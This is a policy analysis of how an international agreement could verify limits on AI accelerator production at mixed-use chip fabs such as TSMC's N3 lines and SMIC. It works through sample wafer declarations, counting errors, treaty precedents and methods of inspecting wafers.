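Planned allocation depends on customers' forecasts. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues wrote that phone-chip companies had placed orders assuming phone sales would grow slightly, although there were already signs of a fall of more than 10 percent. By September, according to Chen, TSMC had adjusted its allocation of advanced capacity because major customers had changed their orders. A plan would still help inspectors, because the fab would have to explain any large departure from it.

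Wafer starts are the earliest hard evidence of what a fab is making, and they come well before finished chips. Amazon's Trainium3 wafers, for example, were due to enter production from early 2026 to support a large increase in output in the second half of the year.

A count of good dies is closest to what a limit on AI chips would restrict, but it arrives late and needs a definition of "good". Designers often sell a die with a few defective blocks as a cheaper product, with those blocks switched off. An agreement would have to count these dies too.

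### Whether shared tools belong to a class

Installed capacity is the hardest of these quantities to divide. If every tool on an N3 line can process both phone and accelerator wafers, no part of the line belongs to either class, and a fab can divide only its allocation and its output. For each type of tool $k$, the limit on production is

$$\sum_c a_{kc}\,x_c \le H_k$$

where $x_c$ is the number of wafers of class $c$ in a quarter, $a_{kc}$ is the time that each of them needs on that type of tool, and $H_k$ is the total time available. The limit applies to the sum over all classes.

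Suppose a fab's wiring tools can complete 900,000 layers a quarter, and a phone wafer needs 15 layers and an accelerator wafer 18. Each quarter, the fab could make 60,000 phone wafers, 50,000 accelerator wafers or a mixture. It could truthfully declare both maximums, but adding them would count the same tools twice.

Each chip design needs its own masks, but they hardly limit its volume. ASML rates its NXE:3600D, an EUV scanner, at 160 wafers an hour. Even at half that speed, the scanner could expose more than 50,000 wafers a month with one mask. Fabs also have to qualify tools for a new product before running it in volume, which slows a switch between products but doesn't prevent it.

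A process step that only one class uses is a better basis for dividing capacity. Phone chips and accelerators share the main N3 variants, and TSMC describes only N3X as tailored to high-performance computing. A16, a node derived from N2, is easier to separate because it delivers power through the back of the wafer. In *Apple-TSMC*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues (2026) expect phone chips to skip A16. If so, the number of wafers that the backside tools can finish would limit A16 output, and that output would include no phone chips, though it could still include server and PC processors. They expect A14, which phones will also use, to have backside power only in a separate variant.

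The argument about shared tools therefore holds for N3. A declaration should give one capacity figure for the whole fab, as an upper limit, and break down only plans, starts and output by product class.

### A sample quarterly declaration

An imaginary N3 fab starts 20,000 wafers a month. Each wafer spends exactly three months in the line, and the fab scraps 2 percent of them at an even rate over that time. Every wafer needs the same tool time, whatever its product class. For the coming quarter, the fab plans to start 24,000 wafers of accelerators, 9,000 of other data-center chips and 27,000 of phone and PC chips, the same as in the previous quarter.

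Halfway through, a phone-chip company cuts its orders, and the fab moves 4,000 wafer starts a month to accelerators. Over the remaining month and a half, that comes to 6,000 wafers. The declaration at the end of the quarter would look like this, with "WIP" standing for work in progress, the wafers still in the line:

| Product class | Planned starts | Opening WIP | Actual starts | Scrap | Shipments | Closing WIP |
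|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 24,000 | 23,760 | 30,000 | 510 | 23,520 | 29,730 |
| Other data-center chips | 9,000 | 8,910 | 9,000 | 180 | 8,820 | 8,910 |
| Phone and PC chips | 27,000 | 26,730 | 21,000 | 510 | 26,460 | 20,760 |
| Total | 60,000 | 59,400 | 60,000 | 1,200 | 58,800 | 59,400 |

Shipments here are wafers that leave for testing and packaging. Every row has to satisfy the same equation:

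$$W_{\text{close}} = W_{\text{open}} + \text{starts} - \text{scrap} - \text{shipments}$$

For accelerators, closing WIP is 23,760 + 30,000 − 510 − 23,520 = 29,730. The next declaration must use the same figure as its opening WIP, so a false entry in one quarter would have to carry through to later ones.

The totals are exactly what they would have been without the switch. A fab that declared only its capacity or its total starts would reveal nothing about it. Shipments by class don't reveal it yet either, because every wafer shipped this quarter started in the previous one. The switch appears only in the starts and closing WIP of two classes. If the new allocation continues, the accelerator row develops as follows:

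| Accelerator wafers | Quarter of the switch | Next quarter | Quarter after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | 30,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| Scrap | 510 | 690 | 720 |
| Shipments | 23,520 | 29,400 | 35,280 |
| Closing WIP | 29,730 | 35,640 | 35,640 |

Shipments take two more quarters to reach their new level. A limit on annual production that counted only shipments would leave inspectors little time to react. A limit on starts would give about three months' warning, but it would also count wafers that the fab later scraps.

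Phone wafers already in the line cannot become accelerator wafers, because the pattern of the first layers fixes the design. If a fab moved wafers from one row of its declaration to another after starting them, it would need to show that the die goes into products of both classes, like the one in Nvidia's L4 and RTX 4070, or admit that the original entry was wrong. A real declaration would need a reclassification column for such dies, with entries that sum to zero across the classes.

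The fab could also temporarily raise accelerator shipments without starting more wafers, by moving accelerator lots ahead of phone lots at busy tools. The accelerator row would then show higher shipments and lower WIP, and phone WIP would rise.

TSMC sends some wafers to other fabs for certain process layers, so the declaration would need two more columns, for wafers transferred out and wafers received. Without them, a wafer finished at another fab would look like scrap at the first fab and an unexplained shipment at the second.

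The declaration would also need clear rules for which chips belong in each row. TrendForce reports that N3 is also used to make base dies for HBM, the logic dies at the bottom of each memory stack. Most of them will end up inside accelerator packages, but they do none of the main AI arithmetic. Counting them as accelerators would inflate that row, so they probably belong under "other data-center chips".

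Good dies belong in a separate table because they are counted in a different unit from wafers and at a later stage. To convert wafer counts into good-die counts, the fab would have to declare its yield for each design, which foundries and their customers rarely disclose.

### What TSMC's published figures leave out

In the third quarter of 2026, N3 brought in 33 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue, while high-performance computing (HPC) accounted for 68 percent of revenue and smartphones for 21 percent, as 黃 reported in *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%* (2026). TSMC does not publish a table that breaks down revenue by both node and platform.

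Without that table, the published shares say almost nothing about what N3 is making. If a node has share $n$ of revenue and a platform has share $p$, the part $x$ that belongs to both can lie anywhere in this range:

$$\max(0,\; n + p - 1) \;\le\; x \;\le\; \min(n,\, p)$$

With $n$ at 0.33 and $p$ at 0.68, HPC chips on N3 could bring in between 1 and 33 percent of total revenue, which is between 3 and 100 percent of N3's revenue. This calculation treats total revenue as wafer revenue, although the total also includes packaging and other services. Other information, such as the known products on each node, narrows the range, but using it requires models from outside TSMC's accounts.

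The HPC category is also much broader than AI. According to TSMC's annual report, it covers chips for PCs, tablets, game consoles and base stations as well as data centers. Apple's purchases fall under several platforms. Mac processors count as HPC, while custom chips for accessories count as digital consumer electronics, according to Culpium's *Apple is Fighting for TSMC Capacity as Nvidia Takes Center Stage* (2026). Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that Apple's M-series processors, used in Macs and tablets, brought TSMC $4.9 billion in 2025. That would be about 7 percent of TSMC's HPC revenue.

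TSMC occasionally gives a figure for accelerators alone. In the January 2026 earnings call, published by SemiWiki, the company put them at a "high-teens" percentage of its 2025 revenue. HPC made up 58 percent of revenue that year, so accelerators were about 30 percent of HPC. Using the HPC figure to measure AI chips would overstate accelerator revenue roughly threefold. The accelerator figure is in dollars and covers a whole year and all nodes, so it cannot fill a row of the sample table either.

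TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026) gives a single wafer total for the whole company. TSMC shipped about 15 million 300-millimeter-equivalent wafers in 2025, made on processes ranging from N3 to ones that date from the 1990s. Its annual capacity was more than 17 million, but company-wide average utilization doesn't show how full the N3 lines were or which products they were making.

Customer data are no more helpful. TSMC's annual report does not name its two largest customers. Customer A's share of revenue rose from 12 percent in 2024 to 19 percent in 2025, while Customer B's fell from 22 to 17 percent. This pattern suggests that A is probably Nvidia and B Apple. If so, the figures allow a rare check on an outside model. Kundojjala and colleagues had estimated Apple's spending at $24 billion, about 16 percent more than the roughly $20.7 billion Customer B paid TSMC in 2025. An investor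 could tolerate that error, but it is too large for a treaty declaration, and estimates for a single product on a single node are likely to be worse.

TSMC must already have most of the numbers in the sample table, since it has to schedule, track and bill for every wafer. It keeps them private because they would reveal its customers' plans. Its annual report says only authorized staff can see a given customer's production data. An agreement would therefore need confidential declarations, with perhaps only totals made public.

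### Separate fabs, tools or production runs

Capacity could be split by product class if each class had its own tools, most clearly if a whole fab were dedicated to accelerators. N3 has enough volume for this, since AI-related chips there already need roughly 90,000 wafers a month, several times the output of the hypothetical fab.

TSMC has built capacity around one customer before. In 2013 it committed $10 billion to 20-nanometer production for Apple, according to Kundojjala and colleagues. Apple then gave Samsung more than 60 percent of its orders at the next node, and TSMC had to find other uses for capacity planned for Apple. Kundojjala and colleagues describe Fab 18, TSMC's main N3 site, as essentially Apple's fab, but it went from 4 customers in 2020 to 45 in 2025. If an agreement dedicated each fab to one product class, TSMC could not fill empty capacity as freely.

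The main drawback of separation is this loss of flexibility. Suppose demand for accelerators varies between 10,000 and 14,000 wafers a month, and demand for everything else varies between 6,000 and 10,000, but the total is always 20,000. A shared fab can meet all of this demand with capacity for 20,000 wafers a month. Separate fabs would need capacity for 14,000 and 10,000, which is 20 percent more in total. In 2017 TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, said that a 3-nanometer fab could cost more than $20 billion. If cost grew in line with capacity, separation would add about $4 billion to the cost of a $20 billion fab.

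If phone demand in 2026 fell 10 percent below the orders in Chiam and colleagues' model, for example, a line reserved for phone chips would have about 44,000 spare wafer starts while accelerator companies were short of supply. A fall in AI demand would be more dangerous for TSMC. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in January 2026 that he was "very nervous" about expansion and that careless investment would be a disaster, Culpium reports. A fab that could not switch to phone chips would give him more reason to worry.

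New buildings are the easiest place to separate production, since the company has not yet installed the tools. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports that in October 2026 TSMC announced a fourth new N3 fab, in Tainan, with volume production due in the first half of 2028. Wei also said that TSMC was discussing the use of capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory, and that TSMC would have to operate any such plant. A plant built for one customer would separate the product classes only if that customer ordered chips of a single class.

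Dedicating groups of tools to each product class inside an existing fab would avoid the cost of a new building. But the fab would need duplicates of tools it has only one or two of, and each group would have fewer backups when a tool broke down. TSMC is also moving in the opposite direction. Its annual report describes extending the automated transport system to connect fab areas, which makes capacity more flexible. Inspectors would have to check that no wafers crossed between the groups.

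With scheduled runs, the products would share tools but be made at different times. In the strict version, the fab would stop starting phone wafers and wait for the line to empty before starting accelerators. Since a wafer takes three months, the imaginary fab would lose 60,000 starts, a whole quarter's output, at each changeover, and no commercial foundry could work this way.

A milder version would let accelerator wafers start only during an announced window. Starting the 24,000 accelerator wafers in the original plan would take about the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter. Both classes would still be in the line at the same time, because each lot returns to the scanners dozens of times, so inspectors could not assume that everything on a given scanner belonged to one class. But any accelerator lot started outside the window would be a violation, whatever the quarterly totals were.

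If accelerator wafers were made only in announced windows, they would arrive in bursts, while packaging lines work steadily, so the stock waiting for packaging would peak at about 14,400 wafers. At an assumed $20,000 each, they would be worth nearly $300 million. That is a lot of money to leave in storage, but far less than 20 percent more fab capacity would cost. An urgent order would also have to wait for the next window. Even so, announced windows look like the most practical form of separation for existing fabs.

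Chipmakers have some experience with segregating production for defense customers. The US Defense Department began its Trusted Foundry program in 2004 with IBM, whose fabs also served commercial customers. The program relied mainly on cleared staff, restricted access and controlled handling of designs. GlobalFoundries, which later bought IBM's chip business, took a similar approach in 2020 when it applied US arms-export controls to its entire fab in Malta, New York. BAE Systems, a defense company, has its own fab in New Hampshire, but that fab makes specialized radio and radar chips in small volumes.

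In 2024, the US government awarded Intel up to $3 billion for Secure Enclave, a program to expand trusted production of leading-edge chips for government use. Intel and the government have said little publicly about how much of that production will use dedicated tools. These cases suggest that separate handling is practical on a shared line, and that fully separate lines need either small volumes or a government willing to pay. They are also designed to keep outsiders away from the wafers, whereas a treaty would have to let inspectors near them.

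### The comparison with multipurpose chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, already deals with factories that make different products in the same equipment. Many chemical plants work in batches, cleaning their vessels and pipes between products. The Convention lists chemicals of concern in schedules. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas that manufacturers also use in inks and dyes. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in large quantities, such as phosgene, which is a raw material for plastics and was a poison gas in the First World War.

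Plants that handle more than a threshold amount of a Schedule 2 chemical must declare whether they are dedicated to it or multipurpose. They also declare their production capacity for each such chemical, the amounts they made, processed or consumed in the past year, and the amounts and timing they expect for the next. The Convention defines capacity as the annual amount of one specific chemical that the plant could make with its process. A multipurpose plant therefore declares a separate maximum for each chemical, and these maximums overlap like the 60,000 phone wafers and 50,000 accelerator wafers in the earlier example. The Convention divides past and planned production by chemical but does not divide the shared equipment.

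The timing rules would also carry over. Declarations of past activity are due within 90 days after the year ends, and declarations of planned activity are due at least 60 days before the year begins. If a plant later plans an additional Schedule 2 activity, the country must declare it at least five days before it starts. Under the same rule, the imaginary fab would have had to declare its extra accelerator wafers at least five days before the first lot entered the line, instead of at the end of the quarter.

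A plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical a year declares its production only as a range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. Ranges protect business secrets, but ranges this wide would be far too imprecise for chips. If the imaginary fab declared a range of 10,000 to 100,000 wafers a quarter, its accelerator shipments could rise by half without changing its declaration.

The comparison is weaker on incentives. The Convention does not limit how much of a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical a country makes for peaceful purposes, so a plant has little to gain from reporting one chemical as another. An agreement that capped accelerators but not phone chips would give a country a strong reason to declare accelerator wafers as phone-chip wafers.

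Chemical inspectors can test samples for substances that should not be there, and traces may remain in pipes and waste after a batch has gone. Residues in a fab's equipment, however, would not reveal whether it had made phone chips or accelerators, because both use largely the same gases, metals and resists. Some dies also have no definite product class until they are packaged, whereas a molecule's identity is fixed.

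A fab is easier to account for than a chemical plant in one respect. Wafers are separate objects that the fab tracks one by one, so its declaration should balance exactly. Chemical plants lose material in reactions, cleaning and waste, so inspectors have to accept some error in the balance between what went in and what came out.

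## How mixed production weakens counting by site

An agreement could avoid asking fabs for a breakdown by product. Inspectors would measure how many wafers each declared fab produces, then estimate how many AI accelerators that total could contain. This is site-level counting, and it uses four quantities:

$$A = \frac{W \times s \times g}{k}$$

Here $A$ is the number of accelerators, $W$ is the number of wafers the fab finishes in a period, $s$ is the share of those wafers that carry accelerator compute dies, $g$ is the number of good dies per wafer, and $k$ is the number of compute dies per accelerator. Nvidia's Rubin GPU has two large compute dies, so its $k$ is 2.

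Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, runs the same calculation backward. It divides accelerator sales by the dies per wafer, the die yield (the fraction that work) and the packaging yield to estimate how many wafers the accelerators used. Sales alone would miss chips that a company made but did not sell. For 2025, Epoch AI had to add 600,000 to 700,000 H20s that Nvidia could not sell after the US license requirement, and about 700,000 H200s that Nvidia held in stock at the end of the year.

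Small errors in the formula roughly add up:

$$\frac{\Delta A}{A} \approx \frac{\Delta W}{W} + \frac{\Delta s}{s} + \frac{\Delta g}{g}$$

An error in the share of a fab's wafers used for accelerators distorts the accelerator count more when that share is small. A mistake of five percentage points changes the count by about 6 percent if accelerators take 90 percent of the wafers, but by half if they take 10 percent.

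### A worked interval

The low end of TechNode's estimate for all of TSMC's N3 capacity in the second quarter of 2026 is 160,000 wafers a month. If a single complex finished that many wafers, and each yielded 40 good dies, enough for 20 accelerators, then each percentage point of the complex's output would be 1,600 wafers, or 32,000 accelerators a month.

| What inspectors know | Accelerators per month |
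|---|---|
| Total wafers and 20 accelerators per wafer, but not the share | 0 to 3.2 million |
| A share of 30 to 50 percent, and 20 accelerators per wafer | 960,000 to 1.6 million |
| A share of exactly 40 percent, and 15 to 26 accelerators per wafer | 960,000 to 1.66 million |
| A share of 30 to 50 percent, and 15 to 26 accelerators per wafer | 720,000 to 2.08 million |

The range of 15 to 26 accelerators per wafer reflects typical uncertainty about yield. In the last row, the upper figure is almost three times the lower one, even though the inspectors know the wafer total exactly.

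Outside analysts know total output much better than the share that is AI accelerators. Epoch AI estimates TSMC's N3 output by dividing revenue by an assumed price of $20,000 per wafer. Its quarterly figures for 2025 are 4 to 13 percent higher than SemiAnalysis's, and Epoch AI suggests its fixed price may explain the difference.

Epoch AI states in its methodology that the four largest US accelerator designers used about 10 percent of advanced logic capacity in 2025. In a separate analysis, it puts their share of advanced logic dies at about 12 percent. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but substituting one for the other would change the accelerator count by about a fifth.

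SemiAnalysis's forecasts for N3 are also hard to reconcile. In January 2026, Kundojjala and colleagues expected Nvidia to use more N3 wafers than Apple by the fourth quarter of 2027. Two months later, a forecast by Chiam and colleagues left at most 14 percent of N3 in 2027 for all non-AI chips, including Apple's. On that forecast, Nvidia would probably pass Apple much sooner.

A low share also makes a hidden program easier to miss. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world's fabs finished about 3.8 million wafers at 3 to 5 nanometers in 2025. One percent of that, or 38,000 wafers, is well within the error of any outside estimate but is about a tenth of what the four designers used.

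### What meters, purchases and exits can establish

Inspectors inside the country could measure the total much more closely. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how they might catch a fab that under-reports its production. They could put meters on chip-making machines or their power supply, monitor the fab's purchases for undeclared materials, and watch its exits around the clock for undeclared shipments. Baker also suggests inspecting declared fabs for hidden machines and rooms, and using satellites and suppliers' sales records to find secret fabs. He presents these measures to show that verification could rely mostly on methods with nuclear precedents, not as a policy suggestion.

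A meter on an EUV scanner would be especially informative. In the March 2026 interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel said that a 3-nanometer wafer needs about 20 EUV exposures, and that a scanner handles roughly 75 wafers an hour and runs about 90 percent of the time. In a 30-day month, one scanner would therefore make about 48,600 exposures, enough for some 2,400 finished wafers. The complex in the example would need about 66 scanners to make 160,000 wafers a month. If it declared that number but had 80 busy scanners, inspectors would want to know why.

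The same meter says almost nothing about product class, because the number of EUV layers depends mainly on the node variant.

Inspectors could try to estimate the accelerator share by dividing the total number of wiring layers a fab made by its total number of wafers. In the earlier example of a fab's wiring tools, a phone wafer needed 15 layers and an accelerator wafer 18. If the fab's wafers averaged 16.2 layers, accelerators would make up 40 percent of them. But designers choose how many wiring layers to use. If the phone designs averaged 15.5 layers instead, the same 16.2 average would mean an accelerator share of 28 percent. To trust the result, inspectors would need to know the layer count of every design and how many wafers of each design the fab made, and those wafer counts would already give them the share.

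A fab's purchases also can't be used to separate accelerators from phone and PC chips, because both are made with the same blank wafers and most of the same gases and resists. Deliveries of blanks only put a ceiling on total production, since each wafer start uses one blank and fabs use some others to test their tools.

Inspectors at a fab's exit can count wafers as they leave, but the wafers are in closed carriers. US inspectors faced a similar problem under the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned US and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. They monitored the exit of a Soviet plant at Votkinsk that had assembled the banned SS-20 and went on making the SS-25, a permitted longer-range missile with a similar first stage. Because they could not tell the two missiles apart by counting shipments, they also measured and X-rayed the shipments, and had the right to open a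 few missile canisters each year. Inspectors at a fab would similarly need to open carriers and examine a sample of the wafers.

Baker's measures are therefore good at establishing $W$ but do not determine $s$. Knowing $W$ would be enough for a limit on all leading-edge production, or for a fab that makes only accelerators. At a mixed fab, an accurate total gives only the maximum number of accelerators the fab could have made, which is 3.2 million a month in the example.

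### From phone wafers to GPUs

Chiam and colleagues estimated what would happen if TSMC moved some of the 437,000 N3 wafers planned for phones in 2026 to accelerators. The rates in this table are their chip numbers divided by the number of wafers.

| Share of phone wafers moved | Wafers | Rubin GPUs | Rubin GPUs per wafer | TPU v7s | TPU v7s per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 21,850 | About 0.1 million | 4.6 | About 0.3 million | 13.7 |
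| 25 percent | 109,250 | About 0.7 million | 6.4 | About 1.5 million | 13.7 |

The two Rubin rates differ mostly because of rounding. At 6.4 GPUs per wafer, the smaller shift would yield 140,000 GPUs, which rounds to 0.1 million.

The dies-per-wafer formula gives many more GPUs per wafer than SemiAnalysis's conversion. For an 814-square-millimeter die, the size of the H100's, it gives about 63 dies per wafer, or 31 GPUs with two dies each. Epoch AI leaves out a 3-millimeter ring at the wafer's edge, which lowers the count to about 60 dies. It also estimates die yields of 50 to 85 percent at advanced nodes, with large dies toward the lower end. That leaves 30 to 51 good dies, or 15 to 26 GPUs, before packaging losses. SemiAnalysis's conversion implies only about a quarter to two-fifths as many.

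The free part of SemiAnalysis's article doesn't give the die sizes or yields behind the conversion, but Patel's interview offers a possible explanation. He said that a gigawatt of Rubin capacity needs about 55,000 wafers at 3 nanometers. Assuming each GPU draws 3 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, a gigawatt supports about 333,000 GPUs, or about six per wafer, which is very close to the rate in the article. The match depends on that assumption, and both estimates come from the same firm, so it is not independent confirmation. It suggests that the conversion may attribute all the N3 silicon in a system to its GPUs, including, in a Rubin system, the Vera host processor, the NVLink 6 switches and the chips that drive the optical links.

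This probably accounts for only part of the gap. At 40 good dies per wafer, a rate of 6.4 GPUs per wafer means that each GPU uses the equivalent of about six full-size dies. Two of these are the GPU's own, and the other four seem too many for half a Vera host processor (each Vera serves two GPUs) and a share of the network chips. Low yields early in Rubin's production could explain some of the rest. Google's TPU v7 also has two compute dies, and its rate of about 14 per wafer is much closer to the formula's. TPUs connect directly to one another and don't need a chip like the NVLink switch, which is consistent with system silicon lowering the Rubin rate.

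Without the underlying assumptions, the safest estimate is a range of about 6 to 26 Rubin GPUs per wafer. Moving 5 percent of the phone wafers would yield 0.14 million to 0.57 million GPUs, and moving 25 percent would yield 0.7 million to 2.8 million. The low end suits a forecast of complete new systems. Inspectors looking for violations should plan around the high end, because a country could use its N3 wafers only for GPU dies and take host processors and switches from older nodes or existing stock.

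The share and the conversion rate also have to cover the same chips. SemiAnalysis's figure of just under 60 percent for N3 in 2026 includes host processors and network chips. Applying that share to the example complex gives nearly 96,000 wafers a month. At 6.4 GPUs per wafer, that would be about 610,000 GPUs. A rate of 20 GPUs per wafer, which counts only compute dies, would give 1.9 million, about three times as many.

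A fab could hide the phone chips lost to a diversion by declaring a slightly lower yield. At 640 dies of 100 square millimeters per wafer, the 21,850 diverted wafers would have held 14 million phone processors before defects, or 5 percent of the about 280 million on all 437,000 phone wafers. If 85 percent of the phone dies really worked, declaring a yield of 81 percent would account for the whole shortfall. Kundojjala and colleagues say only that N3 yields exceed 80 percent for a die of 150 square millimeters, so neither number would look suspicious from outside.

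### Wafers that pass through more than one fab

TSMC sends some N3 process layers to other fabs, which makes even the total harder to assign to a site. Suppose the example complex sends 16,000 of its 160,000 wafers to a second fab for a few layers and gets them back. Over the month, the complex would record 176,000 wafer exits, 16,000 of them for unfinished wafers, and the second fab would record 16,000 exits for those same wafers. Adding the two counts gives 192,000 wafers, which is 20 percent too many.

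Scanner meters avoid the double counting if inspectors add up the passes at both sites. If each of the 16,000 wafers gets 4 of its 20 EUV layers at the second fab, the complex's meters would show the equivalent of 156,800 wafers and the second fab's would show 3,200. The sum is correct, although the second fab never made a whole wafer. If the outsourced layers used older types of scanner, the EUV meters would not register the transfer.

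Transfers can also change the accelerators' apparent share of production. Suppose accelerators make up 40 percent of the complex's starts, or 64,000 wafers, and all 16,000 transferred wafers are accelerator wafers, which the second fab finishes. The complex would then finish 48,000 accelerator wafers out of 144,000, or 33 percent. A count by site would show its accelerator production falling by a quarter even though the company's output had not changed. Inspectors could treat linked fabs as a single site, but if the fabs were in different countries, neither government could vouch for the combined total.

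### A mixed node after every dedicated one

As phone chips move from N3 to N2, so does the uncertainty about the share. Patel expects Apple to take most of N2 (including its variant A16) in 2026 and closer to half in 2027, with its share falling steeply after that. Total N2 output is also changing quickly. According to TweakTown's *TSMC is ramping up 2nm production*, which relays a Taiwanese press report, it was 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in the first half of 2026, a little over half the level expected by the end of the year.

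N2 could easily contribute more of the error than N3, despite its smaller output. Press estimates for mid-2027 put N3 at 210,000 wafers a month and N2 at 110,000. If inspectors knew the AI share of N3 to within three percentage points either way, the range for AI wafers would be 12,600 a month. If they knew only that AI chips took between 10 and 40 percent of N2, the range would be 33,000. An N2 wafer can also hold more computing power than an N3 wafer, so an error of the same number of wafers matters more for N2.

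The mix may then swing back toward phones. Kundojjala and colleagues expect Apple's share to be 48 percent across the N2 and A16 nodes and 67 percent on the next node, A14. The share inspectors calculate for one node would therefore be a poor estimate of the share on the next.

### Chinese lines that make both Kirin and Ascend

At TSMC, the customer's name is a useful clue to what a wafer contains. Qualcomm's N3 wafers are mostly for phones and PCs, while Nvidia's are for AI systems. The clue isn't perfect. Patel mentions MediaTek, best known for phone processors, among the companies using the type of advanced packaging common in accelerators. Still, Fab 18 has 45 customers, and many of its wafers can be sorted by customer name.

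Customer names are much less helpful at SMIC, China's leading foundry. Its most important customer for advanced chips is Huawei, whose design arm, HiSilicon, designs Kirin phone processors, Kunpeng server processors, Ascend accelerators and network chips, according to SemiAnalysis. The manufacturing process doesn't separate phone chips from accelerators either. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) reports a teardown showing that SMIC made the Kirin 9030 on N+3, an advanced version of its 7-nanometer technology. According to Epoch AI, the compute dies of the Ascend 950, Huawei's main accelerator for 2026, use the same process.

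SMIC does not publish how its production is split between AI accelerators and other chips. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, wrote that a "relatively low percentage" of its capacity went to Ascend, because poor yields made smaller phone dies a better business. They put SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometers and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), citing the newspaper Nikkei, gives fewer than 20,000 for the whole country in February 2026. The two figures may use different definitions of capacity and output, but they differ by a factor of more than two, so even $W$ is in dispute.

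Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's production allows a rough calculation of the share. Epoch AI expects 1.5 million Ascend units in 2026. Of these, 1.07 million are versions of the Ascend 950, which has two dies of about 400 square millimeters each, and 430,000 are the older 910C, which has two dies of about 665 square millimeters each. The dies-per-wafer formula gives about 143 of the smaller dies per wafer, or 80 of the larger ones. SMIC's yields are not public, so the table uses an assumed range of 30 to 60 percent.

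The low case covers only the Ascend 950, because some or all of the 910C dies could come from a stockpile made at TSMC. The high case assumes that SMIC made every die.

| | Wafers needed | Share of 540,000 wafers a year (45,000 a month) | Share of 240,000 wafers a year (20,000 a month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low case: Ascend 950 only, 60 percent yield | 25,000 | 5 percent | 10 percent |
| High case: all Ascend dies, 30 percent yield | 85,000 | 16 percent | 36 percent |

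The calculation uses capacity around the turn of the year because an Ascend chip finished in 2026 may have started as a wafer in 2025. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate of about eight months from wafer start to packaged processor. The resulting share is between 5 and 36 percent, and it could be higher if output is well below 20,000 wafers a month. The low end fits SemiAnalysis's description better.

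A low accelerator share would also make a switch to accelerators harder to see. If 5 percent of SMIC's 45,000 monthly wafers were for Ascend, moving another 2,250 from phones would double the number of accelerator dies without changing the wafer total. In the TSMC example, where the share is 40 percent, a shift of five percentage points would raise accelerator production by only an eighth. Patel and colleagues estimate that a single-digit percentage of SMIC's capacity is enough for more than a million Ascend dies, and that its full capacity would produce tens of millions a year. A shortage of HBM currently limits how many of those dies Huawei can turn into accelerators, but it would not stop SMIC from making and storing them.

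Chinese shoppers might not notice a shortage of phones either. Patel and colleagues point out that TSMC makes the phone processors for Oppo and Xiaomi, so Huawei could cut back on Kirin chips while other brands filled the gap. Inspectors who watched only the phone market could mistake the change for ordinary competition.

The list of sites is uncertain too. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of US export controls. A count at SMIC would have missed all of them. Huawei is also building its own fabs. Tom's Hardware reports that two dedicated plants could eventually exceed the current output of comparable SMIC lines, and that their ownership is unclear. An inspector counting by site would need to decide which of these plants belong in the declaration before estimating what share of their wafers hold accelerators.

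## How inspectors could identify accelerator wafers inside a fab

Inspectors could look at the wafers to learn what share of a mixed fab's output is accelerators. Scher and colleagues call AI chips and phone chips "easily differentiated" but also write that a chip's function is hard to discern from the outside.

Each statement fits a different stage of production. On the line, wafers travel in identical sealed carriers, and a 300-millimeter wafer weighs about 128 grams whatever its pattern. Weighing what comes out, which inspectors could do at a missile plant, would therefore be useless at a fab. Once inspectors can see the patterned surface, they can easily tell a large accelerator die from a phone die, though a small accelerator die may be about as big as one. Accelerators are easiest to recognize after packaging, so "easily differentiated" describes that stage best.

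Scher and colleagues' draft requires monitoring of clusters whose combined computing capacity exceeds that of 16 H100s, so it doesn't rely on a sharp line between AI chips and other chips. This is practical in a data center, where inspectors can count the installed chips. A wafer on a production line isn't part of a cluster yet, so inspectors in a fab would have to judge the chip's design.

### What a wafer shows at each stage

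The mask set is the earliest evidence. Each mask has a barcode that the scanner reads when it loads the mask, so an inspector could learn in seconds which masks a lot is about to use. The barcode identifies the mask but doesn't show what the design does. Inspectors could also use a simple camera to pick out the dies in the mask's pattern. The pattern is four times as wide and high as the image on the wafer, so the exposure area measures 104 by 132 millimeters. But opening a mask's protective case is risky, because one particle on the mask can print the same defect in every exposure. It would be safer to read the barcode and then examine wafers printed with that mask.

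After the first few layers, a grid of strips about a tenth of a millimeter wide becomes visible on the wafer, marking where the saw will later cut. Inspectors could work out the die size from the spacing of the strips and count the dies on each wafer, about 65 for a large accelerator and 640 for a phone processor. Fabs already photograph whole wafers to look for scratches and stains, so this check would need little new equipment.

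Die size is the quickest feature to check, but it can't distinguish some accelerators from phone chips. AMD's MI300X, from the generation before the MI350X, has eight compute dies of about 115 square millimeters each, close to the 104 square millimeters of Apple's A17 Pro phone processor.

The arithmetic blocks inside the die are more informative. Nvidia's H100 die has 144 nearly identical processor blocks, each with its own matrix units, and they fill much of its area. A phone processor's neural engine also has matrix units, but they take up a small part of a die that includes general-purpose cores, graphics and camera circuits. Inspectors would therefore need to measure how much of the die is used for matrix arithmetic, since the presence of a matrix unit would not show that a chip is an accelerator.

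Inspectors can see the multiplier blocks most easily after the transistors and lowest wiring are in place, but before thick power wires cover the whole die and hide them. Visible light can't resolve details much smaller than a quarter of a micrometer, roughly ten times the spacing of N3's finest wires, but a multiplier block is far larger than that and has a different texture from its surroundings. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests examining a sample of chips midway through production to confirm that they contain any monitoring features an agreement requires. The same timing suits this check.

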